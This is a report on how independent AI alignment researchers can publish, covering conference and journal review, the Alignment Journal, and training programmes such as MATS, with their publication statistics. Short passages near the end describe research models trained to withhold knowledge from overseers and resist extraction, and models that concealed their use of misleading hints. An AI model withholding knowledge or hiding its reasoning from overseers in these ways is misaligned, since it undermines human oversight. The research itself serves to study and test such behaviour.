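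Authors have reason to be cautious about TMLR's nine-week target. Even in the older records that Robertson examined for *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, 571 of the 5,440 submissions with at least three reviews had no decision yet.

### How conferences decide

A main conference has one submission deadline. Reviewers comment on each paper and score it, the authors write a reply called a *rebuttal*, and the reviewers can then change their scores. An area chair weighs the reviews and the discussion and recommends a decision. The main conferences usually accept 20 to 30 percent of submissions.

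ICLR's organisers describe correctness as mostly objective, although checking it can take a huge amount of work. They call significance "entirely subjective" and say that a research community's shared taste defines it. This makes conferences risky for forum authors, who may have learned what counts as an important question from a different community. Authors can often run a missing baseline during the rebuttal, but it is much harder to persuade a reviewer who finds the question uninteresting.

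ICLR accepted the grokking paper by Nanda and his co-authors even though it didn't improve any benchmark score. They had reframed the forum post around progress measures, an idea already in the literature. This is only one case, but it suggests that authors can improve their chances by connecting a result to a question reviewers already care about.

The rebuttal matters a great deal, as ICLR's organisers found in 2026. A leak revealed the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. According to ICLR (2026), reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment followed, and reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. The organisers froze the discussion, restored every score to its pre-rebuttal value, and assigned new area chairs, who had to read the unfinished discussions and work out how they would probably have ended. If an author had already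 persuaded a reviewer to raise a score, the new area chair had to notice this for it to count.

ICLR also publishes rejected papers under their authors' names. The organisers think people who ask for reviewers' time should be willing to stand behind their papers publicly. For an unknown researcher, this is a bigger commitment than submitting to TMLR, since a rejected ICLR paper may be one of the first things a future employer finds.

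### New limits on submissions and AI use

Like arXiv, conferences have started limiting how much people can submit. ICLR 2027 limits each author to 20 submissions, in addition to the limit of one for papers on which nobody qualifies as a reviewer. Fewer than 0.2 percent of authors submitted more than 20 papers to ICLR 2026, and the organisers say even 20 isn't a reasonable number.

The limit of one paper without a qualified reviewer affects far more newcomers. At ICLR 2026, about 40 percent of these papers had authors who submitted more than one of them. About 15 percent had a single author, or 3 percent of all submissions. The organisers admit that the rule gives newcomers a reason to seek "gift authorships", where established researchers are listed as authors despite doing none of the work. They have asked people to report any offers.

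In 2026, ICML targeted people who submit many small variations on one theme by requiring reviewers to treat an author's other submissions to the conference as prior work. A forum author who turns a long series of posts into three papers would therefore need to show that each one adds something to the other two. ICLR has also promised severe consequences for people who submit several slightly different versions of the same paper.

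The rules on AI writing vary more. TMLR lets authors use language models if they take full responsibility for the result, though it thinks a paper that AI wrote with little human involvement is unlikely to meet its standards. NeurIPS (2026) was stricter with its position paper track, where people had to write most of each paper themselves and could use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The organisers thought AI-written arguments often read smoothly but can stray from what the author meant.

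Reviewers also have new rules on using AI. ICML 2026 let authors and reviewers state a preference between two policies. One banned language models entirely, while the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to judge the work. TMLR similarly lets reviewers use AI to look up notation or fix their grammar, as long as they form their own opinion.

The conference AAAI went further and gave an AI review, alongside the human reviews, to all 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. Each AI review cost less than a dollar, according to a survey of such experiments by the Alignment Journal's organisers. People who answered a follow-up survey rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine measures of quality. The AI was especially good at finding technical errors but weak at judging novelty and significance. Only 13.8 percent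 of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation.

If this pattern lasts, AI will help more with TMLR's first question than with the judgements of taste that decide whether many conference papers are accepted. But the trial used a 2025 model, and newer ones may be better at both.

### Which work fits neither?

Some forum posts are a poor fit for TMLR even if they are correct. The journal publishes research on the principles behind "intelligence through learning", in brains or machines, but a paper on agent foundations may describe how an ideal agent should make decisions without discussing learning. A proof about how training shapes an agent's goals has a better chance, because TMLR welcomes new theory about practical learning methods. The editor still may not be able to find three reviewers who can check it.

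Long arguments are hard to fit into conference papers, which have strict page limits. An author whose conclusion depends on ten steps may end up stating several of them without defending them. TMLR accepts papers of any length, but it gives reviewers four weeks instead of two when the main text is over 12 pages.

Shorter conceptual essays can be submitted to at least one main conference track, the NeurIPS position paper track. Acceptance there would probably satisfy arXiv's rule that position papers need peer review before posting.

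Negative results are easier to publish than people sometimes suggest, because a careful experiment showing that a popular method doesn't work can meet both of TMLR's criteria. Conferences are less promising, since ICLR expects a significant finding to be new, unexpected and important. A negative result is unlikely to impress reviewers unless many people had expected the method to work.

The Alignment Journal's organisers blame the gap on conferences' preference for short-term capability gains and on who does the reviewing. A conference can draw its reviewers from the people who submit papers, which makes it easier to find enough of them, but few will know both machine learning and, say, decision theory. Journals in philosophy or mathematics have specialists, but they often don't know the alignment literature or why its problems matter. The shortage of suitable conference reviewers can also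 sustain itself, because people who never submit to a conference rarely review for it.

The explanation about reviewers is more convincing, because TMLR's own rules list a lack of expertise as a reason to reject a paper. The evidence that benchmark gains are the obstacle is weaker and comes mostly from people starting a competing venue. The grokking paper didn't need such gains, and TMLR aims to publish work on topics that mainstream venues may not accept yet.

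### Is it fair to ask for testable claims?

Reviewers also have good reason to ask for evidence. TMLR excludes bold statements that lack "empirical or rigorous evidence", so either a proof or an experiment can count. If an essay argues that any sufficiently advanced AI will resist being switched off, a reviewer can reasonably ask what "sufficiently advanced" means and what would count as a counterexample. If the author has no answer, neither the reviewer nor a LessWrong reader who upvotes the essay can tell whether the argument is right.

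The request becomes unfair when a reviewer will accept only an experiment on current models, because such an experiment can't settle a claim about systems that nobody has built. The author may be able to define the systems precisely and prove something about them, or build a simple model in which the claim could turn out false. Reviewers should count either as evidence, although they can still question whether the assumptions are realistic.

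Some useful ideas are too vague at first to meet these requirements. The Alignment Forum's loose standard lets people discuss them anyway, and an author who submits them to a journal too early will probably get frustrating reviews.

### The ODYSSEY proceedings

ILIAD, a series of conferences on mathematical approaches to alignment, made an early attempt to fill the gap. ILIAD (2025) described its proceedings as a way to bridge the Alignment Forum and academia. The first issue had nine workshop papers from the 2024 conference. The second accompanied ODYSSEY, the conference ILIAD held in Berkeley in August 2025.

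The organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. They estimated a cost of $850 per paper, based on about 2.5 reviews at an average of $300 each, plus $100 for one reviewer to write a summary. When they described the scheme in 2026, they hadn't yet paid or surveyed the reviewers. The first reports had arrived promptly, but replies after the conference were slow. The first reports may have been prompt because of the money, or just because of the conference deadline.

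The $100 was payment for a *reviewer abstract*, which appears next to the authors' abstract. In 150 to 500 words, the reviewer explains what the paper does, what its weaknesses are and who should read it. The organisers worried that authors would object to reviewer abstracts, but there was very little conflict.

One of the papers, Abram Demski's on *updateless decision theory*, would have been hard to place elsewhere. Wei Dai had proposed the theory on LessWrong in 2009. An agent that follows it sticks to the plan it would have chosen before it observed anything. Demski asked whether the agent would ever want to rewrite itself to follow a different theory. To answer this, he first defined a "fair" decision problem as, roughly, one that rewards or punishes an agent only for its decisions, not for how it reached them.

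Demski then proved that in certain fair problems the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, as long as it trusts itself to follow its own advice. A second theorem gives conditions under which having this trust is enough to justify it.

The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, thought the definition of fairness might be more important than the theorems. He warned that the proofs depend on strong assumptions, for example that copies of an agent can recognise each other and coordinate. Readers who want new mathematics may find the proofs disappointing. He also noted that the framework suits updateless theories better than their rivals, which makes it less useful for choosing between them.

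TMLR's reviewers could check Demski's theorems, but the paper is probably outside the journal's scope because it isn't about learning. A conference reviewer who had never heard of updateless decision theory would struggle to judge whether the question was worth asking. Herrmann could discuss the assumptions because he already knew the subject.

Another paper asked when a wide neural network with random weights behaves like a random function. Each unit in a network applies an *activation function* to its input. The paper's authors showed that the network's outputs for different inputs are nearly independent exactly when this function, *σ*, is nonlinear and averages to zero:

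E[*σ*(*z*)] = 0, where *z* follows a standard normal distribution

A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so it fails the test unless the designer subtracts that amount. The authors wanted such networks as a test case for a conjecture about the limits of interpretability, namely that every very surprising property of a network has an explanation.

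The anonymous reviewer called the result "a fairly straightforward extension of known results" but still useful. A conference could have rejected the paper for being a straightforward extension. TMLR tells its reviewers not to reject work for lack of novelty, so the same comment should have counted less against the paper there.

A third paper offered a mathematical model of why larger AI models develop general abilities. The mathematical model divides a fixed capacity between circuits for single tasks and general circuits, which use more capacity but help with every task. General circuits appear suddenly once the capacity passes a threshold. The reviewer, Rif Saurous, pointed out that nothing in the mathematical model learns, and that the paper doesn't explain why so many general circuits appear at once. It was also unclear which parameter values are realistic. These are fair requests for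 a testable claim, and readers can see them without digging through a review thread.

However, a reviewer abstract doesn't record what the authors changed in response to reviews. TMLR's public threads and revision histories are better for that.

### The Alignment Journal

The people behind the ODYSSEY experiment went on to announce the Alignment Journal in March 2026. They invited selected authors to submit before opening submissions to everyone on 22 October. At that point the journal had published no papers and listed four under review, two of which still had no reviewers.

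*The Alignment Journal: Organization, Personnel, and Scope* sets out three criteria. A paper must be correct, it must improve our understanding of intelligent systems, and it should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The third is much more demanding than TMLR's interest criterion. The organisers say that work that might eventually be useful to someone belongs on arXiv or in a venue that judges only correctness.

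The journal also wants claims that would still matter if a particular model or dataset disappeared. Its editors will normally reject without review benchmark papers, essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and interpretability papers that report findings about a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. Many newcomers' experiments therefore still belong at TMLR or a conference. The journal welcomes negative results, including impossibility proofs, refutations of published work, and failed attempts to formalise an idea if the author can explain why they failed.

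One of the papers under review shows what the editors have in mind. It asks how a person can safely let a panel of AI reviewers approve another AI's actions when none of the reviewers fully shares the person's goals. Let *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on be how much each reviewer would gain from an action, compared with a safe default. Suppose the person's own gain, *u*, always satisfies

*u* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *r*

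where none of the weights *w* is negative, and *r* is never negative for any action the AI could propose. If every reviewer reports honestly and approves only actions that improve on the default, all the terms on the right are zero or more, so the person can't end up worse off. To tolerate *k* objections safely, the panel must still satisfy an equation like this after the loss of any *k* reviewers.

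The authors prove that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient, and add experiments with existing models. The theorem does not depend on those models. Another of the four papers turns a familiar forum worry, that optimising for an imperfect version of human values could be catastrophic, into a model with exact conditions.

The journal has tried to solve the reviewer problem by starting with editors who know the subject. They include Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of safe agents and has a profile on the Alignment Forum, and university researchers such as Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT. The organisers also plan to use language models to find reviewers in neighbouring fields. This seems a fairly safe use of AI, since an editor can ignore a bad suggestion.

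Before the launch, the organisers expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for each review. One scale they considered was:

- **Base payment:** $100 plus $20 per page, doubled for an excellent review.
- **Speed:** $100 for each week before a four-week deadline.
- **Reviewer abstract:** $300.

An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, finished in three weeks, would earn $600. An excellent one finished in two weeks would earn $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote the abstract. Some people, including many government researchers and foreign students, can't accept the money, so the organisers planned to let reviewers donate it to charity. The organisers also worried that editors might favour their friends, and said they would change or drop the payments if they caused problems.

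The Alignment Journal requires a preprint with the authors' names on it, so reviewers can easily see who wrote a paper. TMLR hides the names because it believes there is ample evidence that knowing them can bias reviewers. Among independent researchers, a well-known forum author may benefit from being recognised, but someone with no reputation might get a fairer reading at TMLR.

The journal is more flexible than TMLR about earlier publication. It will consider an expanded version of a conference paper if the authors add something substantial, such as new theoretical results, but restoring proofs that the conference paper left out isn't enough. An author with a long argument could therefore publish one self-contained part at a conference and later submit a much fuller version to the journal.

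## How do training programmes steer new researchers toward papers?

In a training programme, most mentors have published before and the staff know the conference calendar, whereas a newcomer working alone has to learn about endorsements, page limits and deadlines as they come up. Mentors and staff also influence which projects newcomers attempt, how long they work on them and what form the results take.

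The best-documented programme is MATS, whose initials now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. MATS says 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021. It doesn't require them to write a paper, but those who want to can get help at almost every stage.

### From application to extension phase

MATS says it held its first autumn programme in 2026 as part of a move to three programmes a year. The next one lasts 12 weeks, from 19 January to 10 April 2027, mostly in Berkeley and London. Participants, now usually called fellows rather than scholars, get $1,600 a week plus housing and travel. MATS also gives those on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing, far more than most independent researchers could afford.

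MATS applicants first choose one or more *tracks*, which are broad areas such as empirical research, theory or biosecurity. Those who advance then apply to *streams*, each run by one or more mentors with their own research agenda. MATS admits about 4 to 7 percent of applicants.

During the main programme, scholars meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps them plan the project and deal with problems. Scholars usually submit a research plan halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end.

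Scholars can then apply for the extension phase, which funds another 6 or 12 months of research. MATS has recently accepted about 80 percent of those who applied. In a guide for applicants, MATS (2026) estimated that the extension accounts for about 60 percent of the time scholars spend in the programme, so most MATS research happens after the symposium.

MATS scholars can complete the programme without writing a paper. In late 2025, MATS told applicants that their project "may result in a paper submission or blog post", but it required only a research plan and a final presentation.

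### Where the programme favours papers

The strongest push toward papers probably comes from the mentor. In *Autumn 2026*, a MATS list of streams, the Anthropic mentors say their scholars often get funding to finish their projects after the main programme, "usually leading to a (co-)first author paper". Anyone who joins this stream has therefore more or less chosen to write a machine learning paper. The mentors pitch projects at the start, and scholars try some out for about a week before stating their preferences.

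Other mentors want different results. The mentors of one biosecurity stream want to help people decide how much protective equipment to stockpile, and are looking for scholars who might use their findings to start an organisation. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, who mentored scholars in winter 2023–24, listed several Alignment Forum posts among the benefits of mentoring for MATS. A scholar in a stream like Kosoy's may feel little pressure to write for a conference.

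In winter 2023–24, MATS alumni marked each scholar's research plan out of 100, with up to 20 points for describing the risk that motivated the project, 40 for explaining how the research would reduce it, and 40 for the planned activities and outputs. A plan for a series of forum posts could have scored well. But many scholars reused their plans in grant applications, and MATS considered the marks when choosing people for the extension. Scholars therefore had to describe results that an outsider could judge when they were only halfway through a ten-week programme.

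MATS also asked mentors that winter what each scholar could achieve within a year if they wanted to. For 43 of the 56 scholars they assessed, mentors chose a first-author paper at a top conference. They chose a job offer from an AI company's safety team for 23 and founding a new research organisation for 9. By asking a question like this, MATS signals to mentors and scholars that it considers a conference paper a normal sign of success.

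Conference deadlines matter most in the extension. The extension that followed MATS's winter 2023–24 programme ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024. The NeurIPS deadline fell on 22 May, about seven weeks in, and the ICML interpretability workshop deadline came a week later. MATS wrote in its review of the extension that these dates tend to be important milestones that shape what scholars focus on. Research managers met scholars every week and increasingly helped them prepare conference submissions.

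Scholars wanted more steering toward papers. Some suggested matching project timetables and sizes to conference deadlines, and MATS said it was considering "soft" milestones tied to those deadlines. It also planned to keep encouraging scholars to aim for publication. Many scholars said the extension was often the only time they produced legible work.

The timing will be tighter in 2027. The main programme ends on 10 April, and extensions typically start about two weeks later. If the NeurIPS deadline is in early May again, scholars will have about two weeks of the extension before it. Anyone who follows Nanda's advice to start writing a month before a deadline will have to begin before the symposium.

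### How much does a publication record count?

In its public advice, MATS tells applicants that papers, blog posts, open-source software and other substantial work can all show that they are able to do research. It also encourages them to publish blog posts, so a good forum post can help someone get in.

*MATS fellow selection*, a set of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026, gives more detail. It names no author and is not on MATS's website, and MATS doesn't seem to have confirmed it publicly. A note about saving something to "project memory" suggests that an AI agent did some of the work. The amount of inside detail makes it likely that the data came from internal MATS records, but the figures deserve more caution than official ones.

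According to these analyses, about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. Language models graded those who passed an initial screening, and applicants to the empirical track received a combined score:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering made up half of the technical score, software engineering 30 percent and mathematics 20 percent. MATS left the research score unchanged if the applicant's experience closely matched the streams they wanted, but multiplied it by 0.85 if their experience was in a neighbouring area and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one. An applicant from a distant area who scored 8 out of 10 for research would therefore get 4.8, which takes 1.6 points off their combined score. *Are the composite weights right?*, one of the 31 analyses, says the weights came from someone's judgement rather than from data.

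For the two programmes before that, reviewers had given at least some applicants a separate score for their publication record. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, another of the analyses, tested whether scores like this predict who will publish after MATS. It measured accuracy by *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen scholar who published had a higher predicted score than one who didn't. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The results were 0.78 for summer 2025 and 0.75 for the following winter, and publication record contributed more than any other feature.

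These results are probably inflated, because the analysis tested its predictions on the same people it used to make them, and the samples were small, with 21 people in summer and 87 in winter. The overview still recommends keeping the score, calling it the most consistent signal across programmes for both publications and mentors' later ratings.

Unsurprisingly, people who have already published papers go on to publish more. A programme could therefore select applicants for their papers and then cite their later papers as evidence that its training works, even if participants had learned nothing. The analysis acknowledges that publications don't capture every kind of impact. How much the score disadvantages forum authors depends on whether reviewers count a strong post as part of a publication record, and MATS's public advice implies that they should.

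### What scholars and alumni say

At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, over 60 percent of scholars said their publication record was an obstacle to a successful career in AI safety research. They named it more often than any other obstacle, including funding.

The share had fallen since the start of the winter programme, but it had risen during the previous summer's programme. MATS thought the winter scholars had concentrated on a publishable project, while more of the summer scholars had changed direction repeatedly or done work they couldn't publish. The staff said this matched what they had seen, but they didn't measure it, and the two groups may have differed from the start.

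In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and got 72 replies, a response rate of 46 percent. Of those who replied, 68 percent had published alignment research during or since MATS. The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post, at 45 percent, so the 68 percent figure doesn't show how many people wrote papers. It probably also overstates the share of all alumni who had published, because people with successes to report are more likely to reply.

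MATS also asked how it had affected these publications. Among respondents, presumably those who had published something, 78 percent said the work "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have existed without MATS. Combining the two answers makes the effect look larger. Fourteen percent said MATS had sped up their publication by one to six months, 10 percent said by more than six months, and 8 percent said it had made the work much better.

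The survey and interviews after the 2024 extension were smaller still. MATS heard from 16 of 36 people near the end and 18 about five months later. It reported that around 75 percent had published their research in some form, including blog posts and code. Its report is inconsistent about peer review. According to the summary, 57 percent of those who published had work accepted at a conference, which would be about 43 percent of everyone, but according to the main text, 57 percent of the whole group published a peer-reviewed paper. Both figures are imprecise because so few people replied.

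The official totals are newer but harder to interpret. In January 2026, MATS counted over 160 papers with more than 7,800 citations, and by September, over 220 papers with 19,000 citations and an h-index of 59 (59 of the papers had at least 59 citations each).

These totals include papers on which a scholar was one of many authors. For example, MATS's list of papers for summer 2024 includes RE-Bench, a test of how well AI agents do AI research. MATS names one of the paper's 23 authors as its scholar. The totals show that scholars often work on papers that other researchers cite, but they don't show how many of those papers would have existed without MATS.

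### Does the extension lead to more papers?

The publication analysis also counts the scholars with at least one publication listed in a MATS tracking file. It counts each person once, under the latest stage they reached. MATS labels the summer 2024 programme 6.0 and its extension 6.1, so the 6.0 row contains only people who did not continue into the extension.

| Programme | Did not continue | Continued into the extension | Everyone in the file |
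|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 (5.0 and 5.1) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| Summer 2024 (6.0 and 6.1) | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| Winter 2024–25 (7.0 and 7.1) | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| Summer 2025 (8.0 and 8.1) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |

After all four programmes, people who continued into an extension published more often than those who didn't, with the largest gap after summer 2024. The typical scholar in that extension had three publications, compared with one for those who didn't continue. A second table in the analysis has one fewer person in the 7.0 group, which barely changes the result.

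MATS doesn't choose people for the extension at random, so the extension may not explain all of the difference between the 94 percent publication rate of scholars who got it and the 62 percent rate of those who didn't. In 2024 MATS looked for a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and outside funding. It now provides the funding itself and relies on endorsements and a double-blind review of scholars' work. These criteria all favour people whose projects are going well. The scholars without an extension include people MATS turned down and may include some who never applied, perhaps because they had a job or a degree to return to.

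Selection alone could probably explain why so many of the extension scholars published. Suppose the extension made no difference, and the same 57 of the 75 summer 2024 scholars would have published anyway. If MATS had picked 33 of the 75 at random, about 25 of them would have published. The real number was 31. A difference of six is too large to be luck, but mentors who had watched the projects for ten weeks could probably have picked six extra people who were close to finishing a paper.

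Differences in time also complicate the comparison. The two summer 2024 groups started together, but those who continued had more months of paid research with a mentor, while some of the others may have taken jobs that left no time for papers. Even without selection, the gap would not show whether MATS's support helped or whether anyone with a few more months of funding would have done as well. Comparisons between years are even less reliable, because by May 2026 scholars from summer 2024 had almost two years to publish, about twice as long as those from summer 2025.

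The file also seems to be missing people. It lists 51 of the 63 scholars from winter 2023–24, 25 of the 36 people in that winter's extension, and 75 of the roughly 90 people MATS reported for summer 2024. Some may be missing because they returned for a later programme and are listed there instead. If none of the 15 or so people missing from summer 2024 had published, the overall rate would be about 63 percent, not 76. MATS may also find it easier to keep track of the people who stayed longest.

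Another of the analyses reports an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025. Among people from summer 2024, 10 of the 12 who had continued into the extension reported a publication, compared with 7 of the 11 who hadn't. Among people from summer 2025, 6 of the 18 who continued and 6 of the 15 who didn't reported one. The survey went out at about the time the summer 2025 extension began, so the people who continued don't seem to have been ahead beforehand. This is weak evidence against selection as the whole explanation, because the groups are tiny and the answers wouldn't include nearly finished papers.

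The extension probably leads to some extra papers. Scholars said ten weeks was only enough to build momentum, and they used the extra months to finish experiments and write. A fairer test would compare people MATS only just accepted for the extension with people it only just rejected. The 2024 extension had 50 applicants and 36 places, so MATS would need to combine several years of applicants to have enough people.

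### Programmes that ask for a paper

LASR Labs, a 13-week programme in London, requires a paper. Participants work in teams of three or four, each with an experienced supervisor. They spend the first week assessing possible projects and the other 12 writing and submitting a paper. LASR contrasts this with programmes built around "open-ended exploration" and says the paper gives participants evidence that they can do research.

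LASR accepts a preprint as well as a workshop or conference paper, so teams can meet the requirement without passing peer review by the end of the programme. Many teams pass review later. Erin Robertson (2024), advertising the programme on a mailing list, wrote that four of the five groups from 2023 had papers accepted at workshops or conferences. LASR teams had three papers in the main conference at NeurIPS 2025.

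The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months and comes close to requiring a paper. Anthropic describes the goal as a public output, "e.g. a paper submission". In a January 2026 notice, it said that over 80 percent of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. A later version, on the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page, gives the same figure for "one of our earlier cohorts", so it may not apply to recent ones. The figure also counts papers whether or not they were accepted. Fellows can also present their work on the company's research blogs.

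Applicants to the Anthropic Fellows Program don't need to have published anything. According to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), they also don't need a doctorate or machine learning experience, and the main technical requirement is strong Python programming. Anthropic said that over 40 percent of earlier fellows had received full-time job offers. A paper may matter less as a credential for fellows, because a possible employer has already watched them work for four months.

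Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, gives fellows more choice about what to produce. In 2025, Pivotal said fellows most commonly produced a paper but could write a series of blog posts or a policy report instead. In its 2026 notice, it described a paper or policy brief as typical. Pivotal also offers up to six months of further funding for strong projects.

| Programme | Length | Is a paper compulsory? |
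|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks, then 6 or 12 months for most | No, but some mentors expect one |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | Yes, though a preprint is enough |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months, sometimes longer | It is the usual goal |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks, then up to 6 months for some | No, but it is typical |

The success rates don't show which approach works best. MATS counts publications in a tracking file, LASR reports acceptances by team, and Anthropic reports papers that fellows produced. The programmes also admit different people. Each member of a four-person team that produces one paper gets less individual credit than they would for a first-author paper.

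### Do papers crowd out riskier work?

A newcomer learns a lot from finishing a paper, because they have to run checks that they could put off when writing a forum post. Someone who spends three months exploring may learn more about the field but never find out whether they can finish a project.

A paper also helps people who don't have a well-known employer. One respondent to the 2024 alumni survey said that a workshop paper and the skills they gained at MATS led directly to a job in alignment. In the 2025 survey, 32 people credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills and 30 with strengthening their résumé. Skills rank first in the summary's table, although its text places connections and credentials above them.

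The main disadvantage is that the deadline limits which questions teams can study. A team with 12 weeks to write a paper can't spend eight of them discovering that its idea doesn't work, unless the failure is worth reporting. Supervisors who know this will propose projects likely to produce a result. LASR tells applicants that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter, and it sets aside the first week for choosing a project. That helps teams choose the best project on offer, but they still can't take on a problem that needs two years of work.

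Programmes that require a paper put conceptual work at a greater disadvantage than experimental work. A team could finish a careful essay in 12 weeks, but arXiv's rule on position papers may prevent them from quickly posting it as a preprint. An experiment is therefore the safer choice, even for a researcher whose best idea is a conceptual argument.

MATS was pleased that its 2023–24 scholars had settled on publishable projects instead of repeatedly changing direction. This was an improvement for any scholars who had been drifting, but any who dropped a difficult problem because they couldn't publish it in time suffered the harm Byrnes had in mind when he warned about papers changing what people study. Nobody has reported how many scholars were in each position. MATS could find out by comparing mid-programme research plans with eventual publications and asking scholars who changed topic why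 they did.

Longer funding makes it easier to explore ideas and still finish a paper. With a 12-month extension, a scholar can spend the spring on an idea that fails and still write a paper about something else by the autumn. In a short programme that requires a paper, the first serious failure may use up all the available time. Sara Price, who took part in the 2024 extension, thought it was the most valuable part of MATS because it gave people more time to explore independently.

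Scholars also bear most of the risk of an ambitious project. If it fails, the field may still learn something, but the scholar has to apply for jobs without a paper. Of the 18 people MATS heard from five months after the 2024 extension, three were unemployed. A scholar can reasonably choose a safer project, even if the ambitious one would benefit the field more.

Programmes can reduce this risk by rewarding good reasoning as well as results. MATS can already do this, because it bases extension decisions on mentors' endorsements and a blind review of scholars' plans and presentations, neither of which requires a finished paper. A newcomer with a long theoretical project should therefore look closely at the mentors before applying. A mentor who values forum posts and unfinished theory can support a second year of work on the project, but one who expects a conference submission by May probably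 won't.

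## Have these routes changed what independent researchers write?

The prospect of a paper may change what researchers choose to study, as Byrnes worried. In particular, they may run experiments on existing models instead of making arguments about future ones. They may also keep the same subjects but add baselines, related work and more specific claims. Or they may finish a paper first and use the forum post to announce it.

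The order has clearly changed for many projects. Subjects have changed too, but it is much harder to show that publishing was the reason.

### Where research appeared in 2022

Kirchner and colleagues collected alignment research from several media for *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) and used software to group it by similarity, without fixing the categories in advance. They found that the field was growing fast and that several subfields were developing in parallel. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. They also thought that the habit of sharing ideas quickly in many places had made the field hard for young researchers to enter.

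This baseline covers everyone in the field, including people at universities and companies, so the split between theory and applied work may partly reflect who used each site. The split doesn't show whether anyone changed topic to suit a venue.

MATS scholars are closer to independent researchers, since most live on a stipend during the programme. MATS began with a trial in late 2021 to get more people working on alignment theory. Each participant finished by explaining and extending an earlier piece of research, usually an Alignment Forum post, and the organisers posted the results on LessWrong that December. In 2022 the T in MATS still stood for "Theory", not "Transparency".

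### More experiments on current models

LessWrong's *MATS Program* page collects posts by and about the program's scholars. Most research posts from 2022 were arguments, mathematics or explanations of someone else's theory, with titles such as *Can We Align a Self-Improving AGI?* and *What sorts of systems can be deceptive?* A few reported tests of real models. By 2026, most research posts reported tests of language models, such as tests of how well the models follow their developers' written principles.

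Conceptual writing has survived on the forum. Ashe Vazquez Nuñez contributed 11 posts between January and July 2026, several of them about agency or decision theory. One, *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, has 737 points, the highest score on the page.

MATS's own lists of research give a different impression:

| Cohort | Fellows | Works listed | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 2 | A forum post and a paper, both experimental |
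| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 8 | 7 experimental papers and 1 theoretical paper |
| Winter 2025 | About 80 | At least 28 | Of the first 28: 25 experimental, 2 on governance, 1 theoretical |

Comparing only the papers on these lists hides a decline in work that never became a paper. By that comparison, the mix of subjects hardly changed. Experiments make up 88 percent of what MATS lists for winter 2022–23 and 89 percent of the first 28 works it lists for winter 2025. But the earlier list contains only papers, so it leaves out a lot of theory that scholars posted on LessWrong in early 2023, including a 45-minute critique of the "natural abstractions" hypothesis, which is about whether different minds settle on the same concepts.

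The lists suggest that fellows now produce more papers per person. They include about one work for every 16 fellows from summer 2022, one for every seven from the following winter, and more than one for every three from winter 2025. The older cohorts have had longer to publish, so time can't explain the increase. Better record-keeping might explain some of it, and two of the 28 recent papers are about the same finding.

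Some researchers have also turned old theoretical problems into experiments. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows when it knows more than its overseer. In July 2022, MATS scholars wrote posts analyzing how computationally hard ELK is and explaining another researcher's proposal for solving it. According to MATS's list of highlighted research, in October 2026 Lennart Finke and colleagues trained models that other researchers can use to test solutions.

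The models look for security flaws in code but withhold what they find when the overseer appears not to know the answer. To be useful for testing, they must cooperate in other cases, resist attempts to extract the answer, and retain the knowledge they withhold. The strongest model resisted extraction much better than earlier ones did, without losing the other two properties. Researchers can now score a proposed solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) instead of arguing about it, because they already know the answers, but ELK is hardest when nobody knows them.

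### How papers differ from the posts behind them

In May 2023, a team of MATS scholars and their collaborators published *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector*, a post with a 50-minute reading time. Their method takes the difference between a model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and adds it to the model's activity while the model generates other text. This pushes the text toward one side of the contrast.

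The paper followed in August as *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Its current abstract reports tests on LLaMA-3 and OPT, two other families of language models, and compares the method with the best existing methods for changing a text's sentiment and reducing its toxicity. LLaMA-3 came out in 2024, so the team must have added experiments after the first version. The title became more general as the evidence grew. Turning a post into a paper doesn't always narrow its claims, though Nanda's advice about narrowing might suggest that it does.

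In another project, researchers discussed a theory on the forum but left it out of their later paper's abstract. Before publishing their results on a network that solves mazes, they asked forum readers to predict the findings. The exercise was about *shard theory*, the idea that training gives an agent many separate drives that become active in different situations. According to the abstract, the network "pursues multiple context-dependent goals" and 11 of its channels track the location of one goal. This is close to what shard theory would predict. Leaving out the theory makes the abstract easier for outsiders to follow, but forum readers have to work out what the result means for the original idea.

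Baselines are common in the recent papers. Miles Turpin and colleagues, for example, trained models to admit when a hint in the question had influenced their answer, then rewarded them for following misleading hints. Afterwards, the models used a hint without admitting it in 6 percent of responses. The baselines were 88 percent without the earlier training and 99 percent with a rival method.

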